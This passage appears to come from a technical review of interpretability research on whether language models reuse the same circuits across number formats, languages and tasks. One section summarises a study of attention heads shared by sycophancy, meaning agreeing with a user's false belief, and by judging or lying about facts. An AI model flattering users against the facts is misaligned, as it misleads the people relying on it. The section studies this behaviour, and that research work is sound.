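How the problems were selected probably matters most. Naganna and colleagues compare what the model does when it succeeds in each format. De Varda and colleagues averaged their verbal circuits over mostly failed problems, especially in Spanish and Italian, so those circuits largely reflect how the model reaches wrong answers. When they balanced the samples in Llama-3.1-8B, any format's circuit predicted success in the others. They did not report the Jaccard index for those samples, so the size of the effect on overlap is unknown.

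Some formats also differ more than others. Naganna and colleagues' setup relies on each number up to 999 being one token, so numbers stay in digits even in word problems and code. The model therefore reads the same number tokens and writes the same answer token in all these formats. With the Italian "quarantaquattro più ventidue" (44 + 22), the model must first assemble each number from pieces of words, and if it copies the style of the solved example, it also answers in words. Late neurons that raise the score of "66" would then be of little use, and different neurons would have to produce the first piece of "sessantasei".

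Both studies examine the last position, so position does not explain the difference. The choice of layers may explain some of it, because the study of number words includes early layers, where processing could depend more on the wording. Naganna and colleagues found that overlap also depends on how many neurons a study keeps, and a single cut-off for the whole model may favor different layers in different formats.

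Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used EAP-IG on five models and compared edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. They found similar circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" in numerals and for the same expression in number words, where the answer was also a word. The circuit was different when the model only had to spell out the expression without calculating it. (They also found that arithmetic and grammar circuits are largely separate.) The edge circuits therefore seem to depend more on the calculation than on the vocabulary. This is compatible with the low neuron overlap for number words, because two formats can use the same MLP block but different neurons within it.

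The two neuron studies may also describe the same failures in different ways. If the model does not turn "forty-four" into a usable number, the neurons that add will receive poor input. One method will record little use of the digit circuit, and the other will record wrong activations in shared neurons. To test this, researchers could replace the model's representation of "forty-four" with that of "44" before the attention heads copy it to the last position. If the model then solved the problem, the failure would be in reading the number rather than in adding.

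### Narrow rules that several formats share

The evidence on arithmetic suggests that a shared procedure and a set of narrow rules can go together, because a rule that covers only certain numbers can apply in many kinds of text. The 6-plus-9 feature covers only pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9, yet it works in sums, astronomical tables and journal citations. Many of the neurons in Llama-3-8B that respond to a range of results do so whether the problem is written in symbols, words or code.

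A rule about last digits depends on the numbers, as the answer does, so it remains useful when the wording changes, unlike a rule that fires because two prompts look alike. For a researcher who wants to extend a finding about sums to word problems, this matters more than whether the whole collection of rules is called an algorithm.

The collection of rules could still fail in a way that a general adding procedure would not. If the rules push too weakly toward 158 for 226 − 68, the model should get the problem wrong in every format in which it reads the numbers correctly. Comparing which problems the model fails in each format would help separate weak rules from misread numbers. Naganna and colleagues found many problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, so weak rules alone cannot explain those failures.

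## One grammatical task in several languages

Basic grammar is a fairer test than sums in number words of whether two languages share a circuit. Multilingual models get much of basic grammar right in several languages, but models mostly fail at sums written in Spanish or Italian number words. With grammar, overlap is also harder to attribute to similar prompts, because an English sentence and its Chinese translation share almost no tokens. A rule that depends on particular English words should therefore not be active in Chinese.

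### Indirect objects in English and Chinese

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, compared the two languages on two tasks. The first, IOI, works almost identically in both. They translated 15 sentence templates into Chinese, with the names in Chinese characters, and native speakers checked the result. The Chinese prompts use a construction that puts the gift before the verb, so they still end just before the recipient. BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 560 million parameters, scored the right name above the wrong one on every English prompt and 95% of the Chinese ones.

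For each head, Zhang and colleagues counted how often it made a sizable contribution to the residual stream over 50 IOI prompts in each language. The English and Chinese counts correlated at 0.72. As a control, they compared English IOI with forming the past tense in English, and the correlation was 0.48. The heads used were therefore more similar for the same task in two languages than for two tasks in English. However, many of the heads shared by the two English tasks were also active on Chinese IOI, and the researchers suspect that many different tasks need them. They give no correlation between two samples of English IOI prompts, so it is unclear how close 0.72 is to the highest value one could expect.

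Path patching found largely the same heads in both languages, with the same roles as in GPT-2. The mechanism is therefore not tied to English names, but it could still be a rule about repeated words. The giver's name appears twice in both languages, and several of these heads in GPT-2 respond even to repeated random tokens.

The same heads can also carry different signals. Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, another multilingual model. The components recurred across languages, but when the comparison included the directions that carry the signals, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits differed more between languages with more distant syntax (a correlation of 0.83), but this is based on only six pairs of languages, and Franco and colleagues call it suggestive.

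### Two models with no language in common

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 Small with a Chinese model of the same architecture, a distilled version of CPM. The Chinese model is weaker, ranking the right name higher on 84.5% of prompts, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2. Using path patching, the researchers still found duplicate-token, induction, inhibition and mover heads in it. When they ablated its inhibition head, the mover heads began to promote both names, as expected from the account of the English circuit.

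The Chinese model differs from GPT-2 in one part of the circuit. Instead of negative mover heads, it has a head that bypasses the inhibition heads, reads directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name.

Similar circuits in separately trained models are not reuse, because the models cannot share components. They show that a model can learn this kind of solution from Chinese text alone, without translating the problem into English. A multilingual model could therefore have learned a separate copy of the algorithm for each language, but the heads BLOOM uses for both languages indicate that it did not. However, having the same types of head is a loose standard for calling two algorithms the same.

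### A verb that changes in only one of the languages

The second task tests the past tense, which English marks on the verb. "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" should continue with "walked". The Chinese verb has the same form in both sentences, so the model only has to repeat it. BLOOM did badly on the Chinese version, so Zhang and colleagues switched to Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. They used 62 verbs, and the model's top prediction was the right verb for 58% of them in English and 26% in Chinese.

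Some components served both languages and others only English:

| Components set to zero | Effect in English | Effect in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Copy heads (21.3, 21.4, 21.13), which promote the verb and related words | Past-tense verbs fell 142 places in the model's ranking on average | Verbs fell 202 places |
| Past-tense heads (19.4, 19.5), which promote words such as "was" | Right verb kept about the same rank, but present-tense verbs rose 83 places | Right verb rose about 5 places |
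| MLP blocks from layer 20 on | Right verb on top for 18% of prompts instead of 58% | Almost no change, about one verb in 62 |

The contrast between languages is sharpest in the MLP blocks. Without them, the English model chose the past form over the present form 47% of the time, no better than guessing. The past-tense heads seem to work by suppressing the competing present form, which has no counterpart in Chinese.

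But the comparison changes both the language and whether the answer differs from a word already in the prompt, so the late MLP blocks may be needed for changing a word's form in any language. English verbs such as "cut", whose past and present forms are the same, could separate the two explanations, but the study kept only regular verbs. If the model could finish "Now I cut. Yesterday I also" without these blocks, their role would be to inflect words rather than to process English. The Chinese result is also less secure because the model was already wrong on about three quarters of the prompts.

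### An English direction that changes Spanish verbs

English and Spanish both need subject-verb agreement but express it with different words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, studied it in Google's Gemma 2B. They used English sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, like "The executive that embarrassed the manager" followed by "has" or "have". They patched activations from sentences with a singular subject into sentences with a plural one, and the reverse.

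In English, the circuit works roughly as follows:

1. Head 7 of layer 13 (L13H7) writes a signal at the final position that says whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Neuron 2069 in the MLP block of the same layer reads the signal. Neurons in Gemma can have negative activations, so this one can push in both directions.
3. After a plural subject its activation is positive, which raises the scores of words such as "are" and "were". After a singular subject it is negative, which raises "is", "has" and "was".

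For Spanish, Ferrando and Costa-jussà built sentences in the same style from single-token words. Head L13H7 again had a large effect, and the MLP block of layer 13 had the largest effect of any block. In both languages, head L17H4 contributed to the right answer and L17H7 worked against it.

The researchers then tested whether the signal is the same in both languages. They took the direction along which L13H7's outputs varied most on English sentences. This direction cleanly separated singular from plural subjects. When they added a multiple of it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, the model switched to plural verbs. Subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects produced singular verbs. In one example, the model's top ten predictions included "es", "era" and "fue" (singular forms of "to be") before the change, and "son" and "eran" (plural forms) after it.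 Words such as "de" and "en" stayed on the list.

This is a stronger transfer test than most because the researchers predicted a specific new answer, a word from a language that had played no part in finding the direction. They chose the strength of the push on a validation set and do not report trying random directions. But a general disturbance would be unlikely to change the verb's number as predicted while leaving most of the model's other predictions unchanged.

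The result held only partly in Gemma 2 2B, where a different head, L19H3, carries the signal for grammatical number. The English direction flipped the verb form after plural subjects, but after singular subjects it only weakened the preference for the correct one. Gemma 7B also has such a head, but the paper reports no steering for that model.

The Spanish circuit also uses a neuron that the English circuit does not seem to use. Neuron 1138 in the MLP block of layer 17 fires only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in Spanish, Italian, French and Portuguese. It may make up for a flaw in the shared neuron 2069, which also promotes a few plural forms when it signals a singular subject, including the Italian "sembrano" and the Spanish "continúan". Neuron 1138 promotes both of these forms after plural subjects. No experiment has tested whether it corrects this flaw.

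### Heads that carry the output language

A model also has to keep track of which language it is writing. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that carry this information in three Gaperon models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They split 1,000 English passages into a context and a continuation, and translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They then gave the model, for example, a German continuation after either a German or an English context. For each head, they replaced its output in the run with the English context with its average output over the German contexts, and measured how much more likely the first German word became. They selected the ten heads with the largest effects as the set for German.

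In the 8B model, each pair of languages shared five to eight of the ten heads in their sets, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.33 to 0.67. Across all three model sizes, every pair shared three to eight heads. Random sets would have an expected index below 0.01. The heads are mostly in the later layers, but drawing the random sets from the last third of the model would only about triple the expected index.

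French overlapped less with the other languages at every size. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the Gaperon models developed some heads specifically for French because they were trained on a large amount of it. This is plausible but untested, and a comparison with models trained on less French would help.

All four comparisons use English as the alternative, so a head that only signals "not English" would appear in every set. The heads probably do more than that, because the researchers examined one head in each model that mattered for both French and German, and its average outputs for the two languages pointed in clearly different directions. This resembles a single function that takes the language as its argument. Swapping contexts between French and German, without English, would test this more directly. All the languages use the Latin alphabet, so the result may not extend to Russian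 or Arabic.

### Word order, script and sentence shape

Translation removes the shared words but leaves other similarities. In the English and Chinese IOI prompts, the names, the repeated giver and the missing recipient appear in the same order. The English and Spanish agreement sentences share an alphabet and a structure, and the two languages have closely related grammars. A head could respond to any of these features, and neither study changes them one at a time.

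In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) tested six models on one prompt in 29 languages. The English version is "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", which should continue with "speaks". The verb changes with the subject in 24 of the languages, only in the third person singular in English, and not at all in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. Within each model, they patched every head and compared the pattern of effects between languages. The average correlation was 0.59 among the 24 languages, which use several scripts and include Greek, Russian and Hindi.

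The Swedish prompt has the same alphabet, layout and word order as the German one, but Gidi and colleagues found much lower similarity between the inflecting languages and the group that includes Swedish than among the inflecting languages themselves. This suggests that these shared features do not explain the overlap. In all six models, English was more similar to the inflecting languages in the third person singular, where its verb does change.

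Part of this gap may come from the measurement. If the verb stays the same when the subject changes, the clean and corrupted prompts have the same right answer, so patching has little to restore and the head scores may be mostly noise. Noise would also explain why the non-inflecting languages had low similarity with one another. The correlations ignore the sign of each effect, so a head that helps in one language and hurts in another counts as similar.

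Gidi and colleagues also report that shared heads attend to similar things in different languages, with a similarity of about 0.93. This figure is less impressive than it looks because they describe each head by only three numbers (its attention to the pronoun, to the verb's infinitive and to everything else), and about 70% of the attention typically goes to everything else. Even the average profiles for inflecting and non-inflecting languages, which they describe as clearly different, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.98.

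A second study, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026), addresses the objection that a model may just link translated words. The researchers trained a single direction in the residual stream to control a grammatical choice in one language, then used it in others. For example, changing the value along the direction should turn "is" into "are" after "The man near the cabinet". The directions still worked, within and across languages, when the researchers replaced the answer words with new ones, which suggests that they encode more than the link between "is" and its Italian translation. They worked much less well on other constructions or on nonsense answers, such as "dog" and "run". The study covered 15 languages, four models and three constructions. Seven of the languages, two of them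 written in Cyrillic, appeared in all three constructions. The study located directions, not heads or neurons, so it supports a shared representation more than shared components.

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found the same trend among the units that a Gemma model uses for agreement. The overlap ranged from 72% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton, though a model that processes Breton poorly might show no overlap for that reason alone. In *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026), classifiers trained to detect agreement errors in one language transferred less to more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.66 over 272 ordered pairs from 17 languages. Steering the model also worked, but its effect was not proportional to the distance between languages.

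Related languages tend to share vocabulary, script and word order as well as grammar, so a trend with linguistic distance cannot show which of these matters. Comparing Hindi and Urdu could isolate the effect of script, because they have nearly the same grammar and much of the same everyday vocabulary but different writing systems. Both are among the 24 inflecting languages that Gidi and colleagues tested. If the heads used for Hindi and Urdu matched no better than those used for two unrelated inflecting languages, script would probably matter a good deal.

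## How much unrelated tasks overlap

Most comparisons so far are between tasks that researchers paired because they looked alike, such as picking a name and picking a color, or continuing months and numerals. Judging those overlaps requires knowing how much two circuits share when their tasks have little in common. In GPT-2 Medium, the evidence came from only two small circuits, each sharing three or four heads with the circuits for indirect objects and colored objects. Li and Subramani compared every pair of six tasks in five newer models. They also removed each task's circuit to see whether performance dropped more on that task than on the others.

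### Six tasks and two sizes of part

The tasks are adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", identifying indirect objects, and answering three multiple-choice tests. In CopyColors, the model reads a description of some objects and picks the color of one, much like the colored-objects task in GPT-2. The other two tests, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, are science exam questions. The models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B. All five get every indirect-object prompt right, but their accuracy on logical expressions ranges from 57% to 88%, where guessing would give about 50%.

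For each prompt, the researchers kept the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consists of the parts kept for at least half of its prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons. They also used two discovery methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP multiplies the same change in activation by a modified gradient that treats attention weights and normalization as constants.

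The reuse score measures how consistent a circuit is within one task. Suppose the search keeps parts a, b, c and d for one prompt, a, b, c and e for another, and a, b, f and g for a third. Parts a, b and c are each kept for at least half of the prompts, so they form the task's circuit. They make up three quarters of the parts kept for each of the first two prompts and half of those kept for the third, so reuse is the average, 67%.

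The specificity gap is the drop in a model's performance on a task when it loses that task's circuit, minus the average drop when it loses another task's circuit. Suppose a model's accuracy on addition falls 70 points, from 90% to 20%, when it loses the addition circuit. If removing the other five tasks' circuits one at a time lowers its accuracy on addition by 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 points, the average drop is 40 points and the gap is 30. A gap near zero means that the task depends on its own circuit no more than it depends on the others, on average.

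### Consistent blocks, specific neurons

The results depend heavily on the size of the parts:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse within a task | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost compared with removing random parts, as a fraction of intact accuracy | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The last two rows are averages for EAP-IG. The heads and blocks that matter for one prompt usually matter for the next prompt of the same task, but removing them hurts all tasks about equally. Very few neurons recur from prompt to prompt, but removing those that do hurts their own task much more than other tasks. This gap ranges from 20 points in Llama-3.2-3B to 44 in Qwen3-4B. When Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zero, the gap was 1.6 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 for neurons.

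Circuits of neurons differ greatly in size, which can affect how much damage removing them does. In Gemma 2 2B, the CopyColors circuit has almost 6,900 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 1,200. Removing the CopyColors circuit may therefore do more damage partly because it removes more of the model. The ARC Challenge circuit has only about 170 of the model's 239,616 neurons, while the other tasks' circuits average about 2,600. Yet removing those 170 harmed ARC Challenge more than removing another task's circuit did on average, which is strong evidence that some neurons are specific to one task or a few similar ones.

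Li and Subramani repeated the experiments in Gemma 2 2B with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe the residual stream with a small number of active features. The feature circuits were about as task-specific as the neuron circuits. The average specificity gap, as a share of intact accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and blocks. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, and their average reuse was higher (17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons), mostly because of addition. At some layers, the features miss up to about half of the variation in the residual stream. The experiments left that missing part unchanged, so the results cover only what the features capture.

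Features that recur across prompts may not be the ones that solve the task. In indirect object identification, removing the 256 features common to at least half of the prompts left Gemma 2 2B with perfect accuracy, but removing the most important features for each prompt made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

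*Weight Patching* (2026) found a similar pattern on six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions whose results a program can check. The most important heads and neurons for different instructions overlapped little. Restoring 2,000 neurons selected for one task usually helped that task most but also helped some others. The study describes the tasks as sharing a common organization but implementing it with partly different components.

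### How far the MLP blocks drive the result

Chance overlap partly explains the high reuse of heads and blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG keeps 24 components per prompt, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 blocks. If each prompt's circuit were 24 blocks chosen at random, each block would appear in about 92% of the prompts, and reuse would be 100%. The small number of blocks also helps explain the high overlap between tasks' circuits in the two Gemma models, where the Jaccard index between two tasks ranged from 0.62 to 1.00 and the circuits for indirect objects and logical expressions were identical.

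This does not explain why the search tends to select blocks. One reason may be that a block combines the effects of thousands of neurons, 9,216 in Gemma 2 2B, so it can affect the output in more ways than a single head. Li and Subramani also mention that attribution methods may favor components with large activations, but removing the blocks did serious damage, so the scores do not reflect size alone.

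The specificity gap is hard to interpret when removing any circuit destroys performance on the task. In the May 2026 version of their paper, which used plain attribution patching, Llama-3.2-3B lost 99 points on addition when the researchers removed the addition circuit, and 99 points on average when they removed another task's circuit. On ARC Challenge, it lost 41 and 40 points. The intact model scores 69% on ARC Challenge, so either loss leaves it close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Once accuracy falls to that level, removing either of two circuits could produce the same score even if they affect the task differently.

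Smaller circuits avoid some of this problem. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. They also split pairs of circuits into shared parts and parts that only one task uses. In the May version, removing the parts found only in the addition circuit of Llama-3.2-3B lowered scores by about 83 points on addition and 18 points on other tasks. No other task had such a strongly specific part, and the difference was much smaller for ARC and CopyColors.

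Across all six tasks, 17 parts of Llama-3.2-3B recur, 14 of which are MLP blocks. To see what the other three, all attention heads, might be doing, the researchers looked at where they attend from the final position:

| Head | Attention to the start-of-text marker | Attention to the body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| L4H10 | 76% | 10% |
| L9H21 | 42% | 39% |
| L15H18 | 14% | 74% |

L4H10 attends mostly to the start-of-text marker, so it is probably inactive on these prompts. L15H18 is a better candidate for a shared procedure. It puts about a third of its attention on the digits in addition, and almost half on the truth values in logical expressions and on the names in the indirect-object task. This suggests that it gathers the words the answer depends on, but the analysis covers only 16 prompts per task and does not show what the head writes.

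The 78% overlap in GPT-2 counted only heads. The sizes of the circuits in Llama-3.2-3B allow a rough comparison on the same basis. The addition circuit has 57 parts, made up of 29 heads and all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. It shares 26 parts on average with another task's circuit. About 18 of those are MLP blocks, because the other circuits contain that many on average and the addition circuit includes every block. That leaves about eight shared heads out of 29, for a Jaccard index of about 0.13. Choosing heads at random would give fewer than two shared heads.

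The indirect-object circuit has about 39 heads and shares an average of 28 parts with another task's circuit. At least 14 of these are the blocks common to all tasks, so at most 14 are heads. In GPT-2 Medium, by contrast, 25 of the 29 heads in the indirect-object circuit also appear in the colored-objects circuit. The models and search methods differ, but unrelated tasks seem to share heads well above chance, though much less than those two tasks do.

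### Two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP found largely different circuits of heads and blocks for the same task, with an average Jaccard index of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, averaging 0.56. If a circuit describes how a model does a task, two good search methods should find roughly the same one.

EAP-IG's circuits also contain more MLP blocks and lie earlier in the model than RelP's, which contain more heads. RelP's circuits for different tasks overlapped less. Its specificity gap was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and about zero in the other three. But removing a RelP circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.11 of its intact value more than removing matched random parts did, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG. RelP's circuits therefore provide little evidence about which components a task needs, and their lower overlap is weak evidence that circuits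 are task-specific.

The random control is imperfect for some models. When an EAP-IG circuit contains more than 20 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks, too few blocks remain outside the circuit to form a control of the same size. In those models, part of the extra damage from removing the circuit may come from removing more blocks than the control does.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a synthetic task based on Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to argue more generally that more than one circuit can preserve a model's behavior. The overlap between circuits therefore depends on which subgraph researchers report, where they set the cut-off, and at what level they compare components.

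### Whether the overlap is reuse

Li and Subramani question the conclusion that Merullo and colleagues drew from GPT-2. They find comparable overlap between tasks with no obvious shared algorithm, such as addition and science questions, and argue that high overlap may mostly reflect components that every task needs. The circuit for CopyColors, which resembles the colored-objects task, also overlaps with the circuits for unrelated tasks.

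Overlap between unrelated tasks is a fair objection to using overlap alone as evidence of reuse, but it does not explain the GPT-2 result. MLP blocks account for most of the overlap in the newer models, and the 78% did not include them. Merullo and colleagues also examined what the mover heads do in each task and intervened on the inhibition heads. The estimates for Llama-3.2-3B suggest that some of the overlap in heads occurs even between unrelated tasks, and that attributing the rest to reuse requires evidence about what the heads do.

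Li and Subramani also give the opposite interpretation, that models might learn a small set of general operations, such as copying or finding an earlier occurrence of a word, and use them for many tasks. Components common to all tasks would then be worth studying in their own right. This reuse could also help explain how a model handles a new task in its prompt, since the model could apply operations it has already learned.

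The neuron results make it less likely that two tasks run the same computation in an MLP block as a whole, because they should then depend on many of the same neurons. In all five models, the Jaccard index between two tasks' neuron circuits was at most 0.19, except for the two ARC tasks (0.35 to 0.56). The overlap is low partly because neuron circuits are unstable even within a task, but the specificity gap shows that the neurons that do recur differ in function. The neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they can't show whether tasks share computation in attention heads.

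Unrelated tasks also provide a baseline for neuron overlap in arithmetic. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit shares an average of about 50 neurons with another task's circuit, out of roughly 3,200 in either circuit, for a Jaccard index of about 0.02. De Varda and colleagues found an index of 0.145 between sums in digits and sums in English words, and 0.069 for Italian. They used a different procedure, so the comparison is rough, but even the overlap for Italian looks larger than the overlap between addition and a task that needs no addition.

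Because tasks overlap in the blocks they use, editing a block's weights to correct one fact may affect many other tasks that depend on that block. Li and Subramani suggest scoring components by how much more they matter for one task than for others, instead of by their importance for that task alone.

### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used several stricter baselines to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. It compared the heads involved when a user asks "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?" with those involved when the model judges whether a statement is true. The paper calls the second task factual lying, although the task does not require the model to lie. It tested 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and used different facts for the two tasks.

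Pandey ranked the heads by how much each one's average output at the last token changed when the answer X was wrong instead of right. Pandey then compared the top √N heads for each task, where N is the number of heads in the model. Two random lists of that length would share about one head, but the tasks' lists shared 40% to 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

To control for depth, Pandey also shuffled the head labels within each layer. In all eight models tested this way, the real overlap was larger than in at least 99.99% of the shuffles. Other tasks gave a more demanding baseline. In Gemma 2 2B, the 15 most important heads for sycophancy overlapped with those for other tasks as follows:

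| Compared task | Heads shared, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a statement is true | 13 |
| Answering questions, with a judgment of correctness | 13 |
| Lying when told to | 6 |
| Answering questions, without a judgment of correctness | 5 |
| Random heads | about 1 |

A third of the overlap thus appears even when the task requires no judgment of correctness. The remaining heads are good evidence that sycophancy and judging statements share something more. The overlap for lying on instruction barely exceeds the unrelated task's in this model, but it is higher in some others, up to 25 of 34 heads in Qwen3-8B.

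A head's output can change a lot without much effect on the answer. Pandey checked for this by patching each head in three of the smaller models and ranking the heads by effect. The lists for the two tasks shared 10 of 15 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, where ranking by output had given 21 of 32. Three is still more than expected by chance, but the drop suggests that ranking by output overstated the overlap in that model.

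To test whether heads function the same way in both tasks, Pandey took the 20 most important heads and measured the cosine similarity between each head's change in output on one task and its change on the other, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.81, and all 20 heads scored above 0.5. In Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.43, only eight heads scored above 0.5, and some heads' changes were nearly perpendicular or partly opposite. Some heads on the shared list may therefore send different signals in the two tasks.

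Agreeing with a user's opinion, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza, involves no fact to get wrong. In five models, the important heads for this task overlapped with those for the other two tasks far more than chance would produce, but their outputs were nearly perpendicular to those for factual errors (absolute cosine below 0.14). Zeroing the shared heads slightly increased agreement in some models and slightly decreased it in others. The outputs and interventions give little reason to think the tasks share a mechanism, even though the overlap in heads alone would suggest it.

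The causal tests are harder to reconcile with a single shared circuit. Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging whether statements are true moved from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads affect whether the model defers to the user, not its factual knowledge. Accuracy did not fall without the heads, so judging statements does not require them, even though they respond strongly to whether a statement is true. They may carry the result of a judgment computed elsewhere in the model, and only the sycophancy task may depend on that signal. The heads' attention barely changes between right and wrong answers, which fits this explanation.

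In the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, patching in the shared heads' outputs from the clean run restored about 13% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, while patching random heads had almost no effect. But replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages did no more damage than replacing those of random heads. Pandey suggests that larger models have redundant routes for the same signal and describes the set as sufficient but not uniquely necessary, although 13% is a small effect to call sufficient. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B, but this also removes what other components write in that direction, so it does not isolate the shared heads.

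## Running one task's circuit on another task

Li and Subramani removed one task's circuit and measured the damage to other tasks. Researchers can also do the opposite, keeping only one task's circuit, ablating everything else and measuring how well the model does a different task. They call the result cross-task faithfulness. Rai and colleagues measured it on variants of the same task, and several other groups have measured it on tasks that differ more.

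### What the score measures

To score task A's circuit on task B, researchers usually proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on a corrupted prompt from task B and store its activations.
2. Run the clean prompt from task B, but give every edge outside A's circuit its stored, corrupted activation.
3. Place the result on a scale where the corrupted run scores 0 and the intact clean run scores 1.

F = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

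Only the list of edges comes from task A. All the activations come from prompts for task B.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, illustrate the faithfulness scale with the wug test, in which the model must form the plural of an invented word. After "First, there was one trult. Now, there are two", the full model's logit difference between "trults" and "trult" is 3.51. On the corrupted prompt, which swaps "one" and "two", it is −2.41. The wug circuit alone gives 3.29 on the original prompt, so its faithfulness is (3.29 + 2.41) / (3.51 + 2.41), or 0.96.

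Now suppose the circuit for subject-verb agreement gives −1.76 (an invented number) on the same prompt. Its cross-task faithfulness is (−1.76 + 2.41) / 5.92, or 0.11. The score is positive, but the model still ranks the wrong form above "trults". In this example, a circuit has to score above 0.41 for the model to rank "trults" higher.

Cross-task faithfulness can be low when overlap is high, and high when overlap is low. If two circuits of 20 edges share 19, their Jaccard index is 0.90. But if the edge that A's circuit lacks is the only one that brings the word's number to the final position, A's circuit will score near 0 on B. A large circuit can do the task of a much smaller one that it contains, even though their Jaccard index is low. Two circuits with no edges in common can also do each other's tasks if the model has redundant routes.

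High cross-task faithfulness shows that the same components are enough for both tasks, but they may use a different procedure in each. The hypothetical head that writes names in one task and closing brackets in another would still score high, because the intervention lets it do whichever job the prompt requires. Researchers therefore still have to check what the components compute.

### Copying inside other string operations

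It is easier to interpret such scores when the tasks have exact definitions. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations that edit strings. Six take a single string:

- Copy returns it unchanged.
- Echo repeats the last symbol.
- Repeat writes the string twice.
- Reverse turns it around.
- Swap exchanges the first and last symbols.
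- Shift moves the first symbol to the end.

The other four join two strings or delete one of them. The model is an encoder-decoder, in which one half reads the input and the other writes the output.

The researchers trained a mask for each operation that keeps as few individual activations as possible while preserving the model's output. The circuits kept between 13% of the activations (copy) and 39% (prepend, which puts the second string before the first). Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.20 to 0.30, and pairs among reverse, swap and shift reached 0.36 to 0.42. Random circuits the same size as those for copy, swap and reverse would have an index below 0.1.

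Faithfulness here measures how closely the circuit's predicted probabilities match the full model's. Mondorf and colleagues computed it over all output symbols, then only where the two operations require different symbols:

| Circuit | Run on | Jaccard index | Faithfulness, all symbols | Faithfulness where outputs differ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Swap | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 16% |
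| Swap | Copy | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 65% |
| Reverse | Swap | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 1% |
| Repeat | Copy | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 90% |

The copy circuit's score of 0.64 on swap comes from the middle of the string, which both operations leave unchanged. Where the operations differ, the circuit almost never matches the model, so the higher score reflects similar outputs and not a shared way of swapping.

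The results suggest that repeat and copy share a procedure. Repeating a string involves copying it, and the repeat circuit copies 90% of strings correctly even though it contains only 42% of the copy circuit. The echo circuit copies 83% correctly. The copy circuit gets no strings right on repeat or echo, as expected if those operations need copying plus something else. The reverse and swap circuits have the highest overlap in the table, but there is almost no transfer from reverse to swap.

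These low scores may be partly due to the ablation method. Mondorf and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with their averages over the circuit's own task. When the copy circuit runs on a swap prompt, the rest of the model therefore supplies activations typical of copying, which may push the output toward a plain copy.

They also combined circuits by keeping every activation that appears in either one. The repeat circuit solved 6% of echo problems and the reverse circuit solved none, but together they solved 78%. Combining the swap and reverse circuits raised accuracy on shift to 33%, from 7% and 0% for the separate circuits. But the combined circuits lost some of their original abilities. Accuracy on reverse fell from 96% for the reverse circuit alone to 10% when it was combined with the repeat circuit.

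Mondorf and colleagues take the gains as a sign of some modularity, meaning that the model builds operations from separable parts. They suggest that the added activations may shift the first circuit toward a state in which the model can do another task. But a union also restores more of the intact model, which could help by itself. Adding the same number of random activations to the repeat circuit would test this. The model is also small and was trained only on these operations, so a large language model might not be modular in the same way.

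### Grammar and the use of language

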